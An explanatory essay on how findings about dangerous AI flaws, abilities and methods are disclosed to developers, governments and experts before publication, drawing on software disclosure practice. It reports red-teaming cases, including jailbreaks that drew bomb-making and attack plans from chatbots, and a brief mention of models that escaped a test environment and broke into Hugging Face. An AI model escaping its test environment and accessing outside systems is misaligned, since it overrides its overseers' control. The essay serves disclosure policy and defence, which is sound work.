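# Disclosing dangerous AI research to governments and experts before publication

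## What counts as a dangerous AI finding, and who can be told first

Disclosure before publication means telling a few chosen people about a harmful discovery before everyone else learns of it. In AI, the discovery might be a trick that gets a public chatbot to explain bomb-making, an unreleased model's ability to hack, or a technique that anybody with a decent computer could copy. The finder is the person or group that has the discovery. A recipient is anyone who hears of it before the public does, such as the maker of the affected system, a government body, a journal, or a trusted expert.

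Much of this work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Publishing it poses an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. This risk is hard to reconcile with the field's usual practice of publishing openly, often with code and data. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) note that the Montréal Declaration of 2018 includes both a principle of restricting access when misuse is likely and endangers public health or safety, and a principle that AI research should "remain open and accessible to all."

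Telling someone privately before publication is worth the trouble if early notice reduces harm and someone answers. A warning that nobody reads protects no one, and while the finding stays private, people who might have protected themselves don't know about the danger.

### Flaws, abilities and methods

It helps to sort dangerous findings by who could do something about them. The maker of a system already in use can usually fix a flaw in it, and the developer of an unreleased model can hold it back if it has a dangerous ability. If the finding is a method or an idea, there may be nobody who can do anything about it.

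*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not the policy is explicit. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a violation has already happened. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident. The main difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

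Chatbots are known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI model give help its safeguards should refuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently produced bomb-making instructions for anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after the system was released.

In a more recent case, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. They tested each chatbot for under 12 hours and put together plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO judged the plans largely viable. It is harder to say how much the chatbots contributed, since the investigators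 also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. It left out the prompts and methods, and did not say in its detailed findings which platform had supplied what. All four companies responded in writing.

The developer is the obvious party to tell about a flaw in an AI model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can update every copy at once. Getting the flaw fixed is harder when it is in a product that one company built on another company's model, because the company that receives the report may not control the part that needs fixing. It is also harder when the same jailbreak works on several developers' models.

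A dangerous ability is a different sort of problem, because the AI model itself may have nothing wrong with it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic known for his skepticism about AI hacking, got access to the company's unreleased Mythos model in early 2026. In March he showed an audience of security experts bugs he had found with Anthropic's AI in Linux and in Ghost, a web-publishing program. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. Anthropic could delay the release, but Linux, Ghost and any other program with undiscovered security holes still needed repair, so the maintainers of that software had at least as much use for an early warning as Anthropic did.

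Finders and developers may also disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability. An unnamed AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to probe its chatbot before release. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, citing the New York Times, reports that Relman said the chatbot told him how to modify a pathogen so that it would kill more people and resist known treatments. The company made a few changes, which Relman thought were insufficient. When he spoke publicly, he didn't name the pathogen or the company. Spokespeople for Anthropic and OpenAI played down findings of this kind, and Anthropic's argued that plausible-sounding text is far from what an attacker would need. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the public account because Relman withheld the necessary details, which was sensible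 if he is right about the danger.

A model can be dangerous even if its developer holds it back. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an account of Axios reporting from November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson concedes that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The article also cites OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Delaying a release therefore prevents little beyond misuse by customers.

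Methods and ideas are the difficult case. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and research groups, gives the example of realistic fake video, which no vendor can patch because the weakness lies in human eyesight. A finder could notify researchers who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one, and checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people to warn without announcing that there is something to warn about, and this problem seems to have no clean solution.

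Safety research also produces such methods. Testers need good techniques for drawing out a model's abilities to learn whether it could help with a weapon, and *The Singapore Consensus* identifies techniques for eliciting more dangerous abilities as possibly too sensitive to share. In 2018, computer scientists were already arguing about what to do with results like these. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University favored publishing them with a discussion of countermeasures, while Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security thought that in rare cases researchers should not publish at all.

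The boundaries between types of findings are blurry. A sentence that jailbreaks one chatbot is a flaw, but a general recipe for generating such sentences is more like a method if it works on most chatbots on the market. A finder who treats that recipe as a flaw and reports it to only one company leaves the other companies' chatbots exposed.

### What each recipient can do

Developers can do the most with a report, because they can reproduce the problem, retrain the model, add a filter, postpone a release or withdraw a product. But they first triage incoming reports, deciding which to examine and which to drop. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it (website, programming interface or somebody else's app) and where the finder was, since laws differ from place to place. Most of the reporting forms in the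 survey ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that 36% of the vendors had no disclosure channel.

A coordinator is a third party that takes reports, passes them to everyone affected and arranges the date of publication. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, does this for software. AI needs a coordinator too, because developers who receive a report do not, by default, share it with their competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) sketches how a coordinator could route reports by subscription, so that the finder writes one report instead of one for each recipient. Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama model, and a government agency to reports tagged as affecting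 cybersecurity.

Unlike anyone else on the list, government bodies can test a model themselves, warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, and order a company to stop. In the United States, testing falls to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reports from November 2026 call by its new name, CAISSI. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without early disclosure, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Disclosure is still mostly voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but neither side has to say whether a review took place. Developers' own promises are also weak. *Evaluating AI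 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company half marks for information sharing because its framework relies on words like "may" and "aim to."

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released two new models, the US administration barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone to comply. A company that saw this happen might well hesitate to volunteer a dangerous finding. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that legal and reputational risk could also discourage disclosure, and suggested safe-harbor rules to protect those who disclose a danger before a remedy exists.

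Journals and funders can play a role when the finding is a piece of research. A journal can ask for cuts, hold a paper, or vouch for the date of an unpublished result so that the finder does not lose credit by waiting. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, though these sometimes make it harder to withhold a dangerous finding. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that discovers a serious risk halfway through a project whose funding requires it to publish everything. Neither a journal nor a funder has much control over someone who simply posts a paper online.

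Researchers can also take a finding to an individual expert, who can't compel anyone to act but can tell them whether the danger is real and suggest a countermeasure or the right official to call. For a method with no owner, an expert may be the only possible recipient. The Partnership on AI has proposed a standing pool of experts, bound by non-disclosure agreements, whom researchers could consult before deciding whether to publish.

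Different recipients can receive different levels of detail. Participants in the risk-modeling workshop favored sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. So an expert might learn that a certain kind of jailbreak exists, while the developer gets its exact text.

### Four ways of holding back

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choice of how to release a result into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Who makes the choice is a separate matter. Most standard terms for release describe some combination of these.

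Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a problem, then publishing after a fix or an agreed period, called the embargo. For example, a researcher who had found the Morse code jailbreak would write to the developer, agree to keep quiet for, say, sixty days, and publish once the developer had repaired the safeguard or the sixty days had run out.

In pre-publication review, a government, funder or journal examines a manuscript and may ask for it to be changed, delayed or withheld. In 2012, for example, the journal *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The purpose of review is to give someone other than the finder a say in the outcome, and this is also what people usually object to.

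Staged release is publishing a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, releasing four sizes of the model over nine months. Staging only works while the developer controls the later stages, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) compares GPT-2 with a case where the developer lost that control. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that anyone needs to run a copy) later. The weights leaked after 12 days.

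Limited release gives the full model or result only to vetted users, often those who defend against its misuse. A developer with a model that excels at finding software bugs might give it only to the people who maintain operating systems. Developers often combine the two kinds of release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that starts with a small, selected group and widens access as long as no problems appear.

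People disagree about whether the existence of a withheld result should itself be public. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with the dangerous parts redacted, sharing with vetted recipients, and delayed release. Even researchers who delay release would announce at once that the work exists and why it is on hold. This keeps them honest because others can question the decision. The Partnership on AI is more wary, and notes that merely announcing a new capability could sometimes be dangerous. Each position seems right for different findings. Other researchers learn little from hearing that a jailbreak exists, but they learn more from hearing that somebody has solved a problem they had thought impossible.

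### "Responsible" and "coordinated"

Coordinated disclosure used to be called "responsible disclosure", and many people still use that name. Katie Moussouris explained the objection to it in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), when the company dropped the term. Most vendors took responsible disclosure to mean that the finder told only the vendor until the vendor issued a fix. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish everything to everyone at once so that vendors had to hurry. Calling one of these positions "responsible" rather prejudges the argument. Dino Dai Zovi, an independent security researcher, said in Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the term was loaded and implied that anything outside Microsoft's strict definition was irresponsible. A vendor can call it irresponsible to publish without a fix, but the finder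 can say the same of a vendor who takes a year to produce one.

CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* treats the two terms as otherwise identical. That is nearly true, except that Microsoft's version allowed details to come out before a fix if attackers were already using the flaw. It did not add a deadline, though Dai Zovi wanted Microsoft to adopt the 60-day limit that Google had recently announced.

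The word "responsible" has a further problem in AI, where the Partnership on AI worries about companies that keep results secret to protect their intellectual property and call this social responsibility. Outsiders can at least check a claim that disclosure was "coordinated", because it depends on whether the finder told someone.

The weakness of coordinated disclosure is that it needs the vendor's cooperation. If a vendor never replied, Microsoft advised the finder to try publishing a warning with limited details and no working attack code before releasing everything. CERT/CC accepts that the finder may publish when the proposed period ends. Both rules assume that a vendor has had the chance to fix something. The finder of a dangerous method may have no vendor to contact, and so no agreed period to wait before publishing.

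## When holding a finding back reduces harm

Holding a finding back makes sense if publication would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people who want to prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the factors to consider on each side. They consider only deliberate misuse, not accidents. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

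### What attackers gain

The framework starts with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession." A government that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who can build their own text generator, in which case it would learn little from a paper on text generators. But it would be a mistake to ignore the many less capable attackers just because the most capable one doesn't need the paper.

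Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that somebody else is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this shouldn't count, and that a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every lab publishes because it expects the others to, nobody ever holds anything back. This seems like the right way to choose a norm, but it is less help to a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out next month, since withholding her own will delay the finding by only a month, whatever the norm is.

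To use a paper, attackers also have to notice it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory and years of practice. Even defensive research can help an attacker, because the design of a detection system shows what to avoid.

Publication matters most to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps strong teams that couldn't quite have found it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones could write it from the paper. A model's trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training. A researcher can publish the paper and withhold the weights, but other people often then make the method easier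 to use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of information hazards in *Information Hazards* (2011), and *Types of information hazards* summarizes his categories. A data hazard is specific information that creates risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details, and an attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a dangerous thing that is already "known." Removing the numbers from a paper can deal with a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard. Attention hazards also make it harder to judge whether others would have had the information without the disclosure, because a method can go unnoticed in an obscure paper for years until a prominent warning draws notice to it.

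### What defenders gain

Defenders might also already know about the weakness. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and may be more likely than any attacker to discover a trick that works on its platform. If publication only alerts defenders to a weakness, its value depends on how many weaknesses there are. Alerting them to one of a thousand hidden flaws is useful, but there is little point if the technology has a single, obvious misuse.

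Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution if a finding were published, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. The owner of a website can repair it for all users at once, but fixing faulty door locks would require thousands of building owners to pay for new ones.

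The last two considerations, whether a solution exists and whether it can spread, probably settle most cases. They are also where AI research differs most from software security, the field AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from.

### A software bug and a cloned voice

When someone finds an ordinary bug in a web browser, it makes sense to tell the maker first and everyone else after the patch. The maker needs the information most and can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and most copies of the browser install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the bug themselves, since bugs are plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. Publishing after the patch therefore gives attackers little and teaches other programmers something.

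Suppose someone finds a cheap way to imitate any person's voice. Criminals have already used artificial speech to pose as a chief executive on the phone, a case Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. The weakness is people's useful habit of trusting a voice they recognize, and as with fake video, no vendor can patch it.

Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to get past a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake news generator Grover, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector had many of the new ones to learn from. Warning the public is another common suggestion, but people who take the warning seriously may start to distrust true information too.

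So publishing the voice method would help attackers a lot and defenders only a little. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity could stop doing so, and it would benefit from hearing about the method before criminals do. But many separate institutions would have to make this change, which would be slow, and most of them don't need to know how the method works.

Some flaws can be fixed, but only with considerable expense and inconvenience. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The owner could replace all the locks with ones that have no master key, but that would be expensive and less convenient. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Blaze had followed the custom of computer security, where fixes are cheap, but the locksmiths were thinking about locks, which are expensive to replace.

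A similar mismatch appeared in AI in 2019. Aaron Gokaslan, a student who had helped replicate OpenAI's GPT-2, criticized the company's delay of several months, noting that software researchers often wait only about one. A month's delay is sensible if somebody uses it to write a patch, but there is no particular reason to choose a month for a text generator, since nobody can patch its misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count cases, and their argument depends on AI misuse exploiting social habits more than computer code. Voice cloning fits that description, but a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers fits it much less, and there the comparison with computer security still works fairly well.

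### How likely must an answer be?

The recipient of a private warning may ignore it even when a fix exists. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

In a simple example, the maker of a product needs 60 days to fix a flaw once it starts work, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw themselves in any 60 days. The finder can publish at once, which gets the maker working but also tells every attacker, or she can write to the maker privately and publish on day 90 if she hears nothing. One way to compare these choices is to count the days on which attackers know about the flaw and users have no fix.

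| What happens | Expected exposure before publication | Exposure after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder publishes at once | 0 | 60 days | 60 days |
| The maker answers the private notice | 10% × 30 = 3 days | 0 | 3 days |
| The maker ignores it and the finder publishes on day 90 | 15% × 45 = 6.75 days | 60 days | about 67 days |

In the second row, attackers who find the flaw do so halfway through the 60 days on average, which leaves 30 days of exposure. In the third row, they have 90 days to look, so their chance of finding the flaw rises to 15% and the average exposure rises to 45 days. The maker then needs another 60 days after publication.

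If the maker answers with probability *q*, the expected exposure from private notice is 3*q* + 66.75(1 − *q*) days. This is lower than 60 days when *q* is greater than 6.75 ÷ 63.75, or about 11%. The threshold is low because private notice saves 57 days if the maker answers and adds only about 7 if it doesn't. On these numbers, it is worth writing to the maker even if it probably won't answer.

The result changes if attackers are better at finding flaws. If they have a 50% chance of finding the flaw within 60 days, private notice leads to 15 days of exposure when the maker answers and about 94 when it doesn't, so the chance of an answer has to exceed 43% for private notice to reduce harm. Giving a silent maker only 45 days, and extending the deadline if it replies, lowers the original threshold from 11% to about 3%. A finder who expects silence should therefore usually try a shorter deadline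 before giving up on private notice.

If attackers are already using the flaw, private notice can leave users exposed for longer than immediate publication would. Exposure lasts 60 days with immediate publication, compared with 60 days under private notice if the maker responds and 150 if it doesn't.

The calculation has other problems, which bias it in different directions. It treats a day when one criminal gang knows about the flaw as equal to a day when everybody does, which makes private notice look worse than it is. It also leaves out a benefit of publication, which is that people who read about a flaw can stop using the product. Finally, it assumes that publication will prompt a maker who ignored a private letter to act, which is often the reason for publishing but isn't guaranteed.

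If no fix is possible, publishing immediately gives 365 days of exposure over the first year. Publishing on day 90 gives about 282 days (the remaining 275, plus the 6.75 expected before publication), whether or not anyone replies to the finder. If the finder says nothing all year and the attackers' chances keep growing at the same steady rate, the attackers have a 61% chance of finding the method, and the expected exposure is about 111 days. The 11% threshold no longer applies, because waiting gives less exposure than publishing immediately even if nobody replies, and permanent silence gives less than either.

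This result follows largely from the calculation's assumption that the only benefit of publication is causing a fix. If defenders can do something short of a fix, such as getting banks to stop relying on voices to identify customers, an answer matters again and the question is how long they need.

AI researchers came to a similar view at a dinner hosted by the Partnership on AI and OpenAI in March 2019. The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company, deciding whether to publish hypothetical breakthroughs such as a video generator and a tool for finding software flaws. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report that one lab's refusal to publish may only delay similar work elsewhere by a few months or years. They suggest considering how long the delay would be and what defenders could do with the time. Several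 participants doubted that a company could keep a large development secret even that long, because of leaks to the press.

### When several groups hold the same finding

In the calculation, only the finder could publish. But several groups often make the same discovery, and any one of them can publish it even if the others want to hold it back.

Suppose ten groups, none of them selfish or careless, hold a finding that should stay private, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it and publishing. The chance that all ten keep it private is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%.

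*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the problem its name. In its model, each group's estimate of the value of acting is the true value plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is above zero. The most optimistic group therefore decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single group will wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

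The 40% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. But research groups read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that somebody publishes.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position should lower their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. The natural way to do this is to talk to the other groups, but a group may not know who the others are, and telling them may itself be the disclosure in dispute.

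Without talking to the others, a group can still assume that it is probably the most optimistic one and require a larger estimated benefit before it acts. In one worked example, where the true value and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 when there are two groups and 1 when there are four. Groups can also leave the decision to a majority vote, a law or an existing custom, even if they still think the decision is wrong. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect people to adopt it.

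The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. Giving every reviewer a veto would prevent excessive publication but keep too much research secret. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, they will block about 40% of harmless papers.

A finder who privately consults an expert gets a second opinion, as the principle of conformity recommends, but the expert could also leak the finding. If she consults five people and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 23%. This is a reason to consult one or two people who know the subject well before writing to a long list.

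Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to the principle, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that the historical record doesn't support the principle.

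Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than those who did damage. They also think earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone may have done some good. Scientists today win prizes for being first, and may need a push the other way. That seems plausible for a researcher racing to publish a new attack method, but less so for an employee whose company wants everyone to conform.

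### Rules for labs and conferences

Researchers can defer only to norms that exist. The Partnership on AI tried to supply some in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

Individual researchers should say more in their papers about what the work contributes, why they did it, what harm might follow, and how much computing it took. The computing figure is useful because it shows how easily someone else could train a similar model. Researchers should also regularly discuss possible harm with colleagues. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change direction, and should praise people who point out risks.

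The Partnership recommends that peer reviewers at conferences and journals check whether authors have thought seriously about the consequences of their work. It also recommends that a separate panel, with experts from several fields, decide what to do about a paper that looks dangerous. The panel could ask for cuts, a staged release or restricted access to the code. The Partnership warns the panel against relying only on the risks that authors list, since authors would soon learn to list fewer. It also admits that a thorough discussion of possible misuse could guide attackers, and suggests that reviewers might see parts of it that the public does not.

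Most of the Partnership's recommendations are for more disclosure. It wants redaction and staged release only in rare cases where the risks of open publication outweigh the benefits. The recommendations are of limited use to someone who finds a flaw, because a panel that first sees a paper at submission can't make up for months in which nobody warned the people who could have acted.

In 2019, AI researchers disagreed even on this. Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 of them after the dinner, and sizable groups favored each of three approaches: openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing within trusted circles. They agreed, though, that any restrictions should follow a common standard. The sample was small and not random, so it is weak evidence of the field's opinion at the time, and weaker evidence of opinion now.

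The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under control, had gone much further the year before. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default." It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all its findings. OpenAI's Jack Clark said at the time that the step was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences.

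MIRI's main worry was that it couldn't tell in advance where an idea would lead. Some ideas are like interval arithmetic, a way of tracking rounding errors that makes calculations more reliable but not faster. An AI safety idea of this kind would be fine to share. Others are like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of methods that can recognize a picture of a cat, though it can't do so by itself. An idea of this second kind might speed up dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out which kind an idea was.

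MIRI also adopted the policy because its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas they might later have to keep secret, and that they thought more freely in meetings where everybody knew nothing would get out. The policy let them have the idea first and worry about publication afterwards. MIRI also thought its half-finished ideas weren't much use to outsiders and took a long time to explain.

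MIRI expected its policy of not publishing to make recruiting researchers harder, reduce outside feedback, and leave donors unable to see what they were funding. The evidence that secrecy helped its researchers think was their own impression, which is very hard to check when the work isn't published. In 2018 MIRI deliberately left outreach to others, but by 2024 it had moved towards policy and outreach, a change that a reader welcomed in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

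MIRI's policy isn't coordinated disclosure, because it has no recipient and no publication date. That may not matter much if an idea has no fix and no one outside MIRI could defend against it. But if MIRI was wrong about either, most of the people who could have pointed out the mistake were outside the organization.

### The case for openness

The arguments for holding a finding back depend on someone being able to tell which findings are dangerous and who should hear about them. Supporters of openness have good reasons to doubt that anyone can do either.

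One reason to publish is that other researchers can check a claim only if they know what the test was. A claim that an AI model can help make a weapon might be wrong, and so might a claim that a company has fixed the problem. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that openness lets researchers build on each other's work and spreads its benefits more widely. The usual reply is that a second, trusted laboratory can repeat the test in private. This would catch many errors, but researchers tend to choose a laboratory they get on with, and the most useful critic may be someone who thinks the claim is nonsense.

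Outsiders also can't hold AI companies to account without knowing what they are building. ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, requested the essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which argues that secrecy about test results is dangerous. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and governments tend to act when they can see what a system can do. People who work with language models already understand their abilities well, so publication mostly informs everyone else. The author's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides.

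That guess deserves about as much weight as its author gives it. The author was also comparing better public understanding with faster AI progress, which is a different risk from misuse. The argument for publishing is strong for a finding like "this model can find serious software flaws," and much weaker for the exact text of a jailbreak that still works. A researcher can often publish the first and withhold the second.

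Private disclosure can leave out defenders who could have helped. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source software, where programmers all over the world may spot and repair a flaw, with a minefield, where an army has little to learn from publishing a map of its mines. AI has many potential helpers like those programmers, and someone who reports a finding only to five large companies will miss most of them. Doing so also gives those companies a head start over their smaller competitors. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that restricted release could leave a few rich companies and countries in control of AI.

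A finder can publish when the embargo ends, so that the defenders who were left out eventually learn of the finding. This works well if they would have helped write a patch, since they lose only a few weeks, but the delay is harmful if they are the people under attack. With voice cloning, they include every accountant who might get a call in the boss's cloned voice. These people need to know at once that voices are easy to fake, but they don't need the method. An early public warning without the details would serve them better than full publication or silence, provided it doesn't give attackers a new idea.

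The hardest objection to answer is that secrecy benefits companies, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting a trade secret. Withholding a model also brings a company some free publicity for having built something so powerful. Whittlestone and Ovadya propose established procedures for these decisions, so that a laboratory can't simply cite the risk of misuse and keep its advances to itself. Such procedures need outsiders who can see the finding and overrule the company, and a company with a trade secret to protect has strong reason to resist giving them that access and authority.

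## Telling the maker first: software flaws and flaws in AI systems

Security researchers and software companies argued for decades about how long someone who finds a flaw should keep it private, and eventually settled on a routine that both sides mostly accept. Many proposals for reporting AI flaws are based on that routine. It works fairly well when one developer can fix the problem alone, but less well when several developers share the problem or nobody agrees on what would count as a fix.

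### From report to advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a home router obeys commands from strangers on the internet. She looks up the maker's security contact and sends a report with the router's model, the software version, the steps to reproduce the problem and the date she plans to publish. The maker acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw on its own routers. If it succeeds, it decides how urgent the flaw is and writes a patch.

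The patch needs testing too. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, reports that a maker's first patch has sometimes been incomplete or created a new flaw. The finder can catch these problems if the maker shows her the patch early.

The embargo lasts from the first message to the day of publication. It ends with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and the patch to install. Most flaws also get a number in CVE, a shared catalogue, so that everybody can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Users then have to install the patch, and many are slow to do so.

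A coordinator helps if the maker doesn't answer or if many makers' products have the same flaw. CERT/CC, which the US military's research agency DARPA founded in 1988, first checks the report and decides whether to take it on. It can turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because it lacks the time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If it accepts the report, it contacts the makers and plans an advisory.

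Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC generally gives early notice of a flaw to anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. That can include makers whose products don't have the flaw, independent experts, CERT/CC's sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. Project Zero normally tells only the maker and asks makers not to pass its reports on unnecessarily, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who is included.

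### What a deadline does

CERT/CC publishes a software flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists, so a maker can't delay publication by not replying. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

The 45-day rule dates from October 2000, when some people thought it was far too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days." CERT/CC answers that large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't make the patch arrive any earlier.

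Project Zero gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. A maker that needs slightly longer can get 14 more days if it commits to releasing the fix in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days. If the maker decides not to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, because it believes a maker who doesn't consider the flaw a security problem has no reason to keep it secret.

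The team adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent over a decade letting makers choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Without a deadline, a maker saves money by waiting, and its users, who bear the risk, don't know there is a flaw to complain about. A deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because it will look bad if the details come out before the patch.

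Makers have fixed most flaws on time since then. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years. These are Google's own figures, and they don't include makers who got the same kind of report without a deadline, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline. Project Zero also believes that some makers handled its reports before other people's because those had no deadline. If so, part of the gain came from making other users wait longer for fixes.

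Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw usually isn't reckless. A working attack on a modern phone or browser normally needs several flaws in sequence, and a Project Zero report typically describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a substitute for that flaw. This argument is reasonable for browser bugs but much weaker for jailbreaks, which may be usable as soon as somebody reads them.

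In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of also giving the public some notice at the start of the 90 days. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces who received the report, which product it concerns, when Project Zero filed it and when the deadline expires. It withholds all technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the team increasingly found flaws in components such as chips and their drivers. A component's maker might have a fix ready that phone manufacturers hadn't yet added to their products. With early notice, those manufacturers know to ask the component's maker about a fix.

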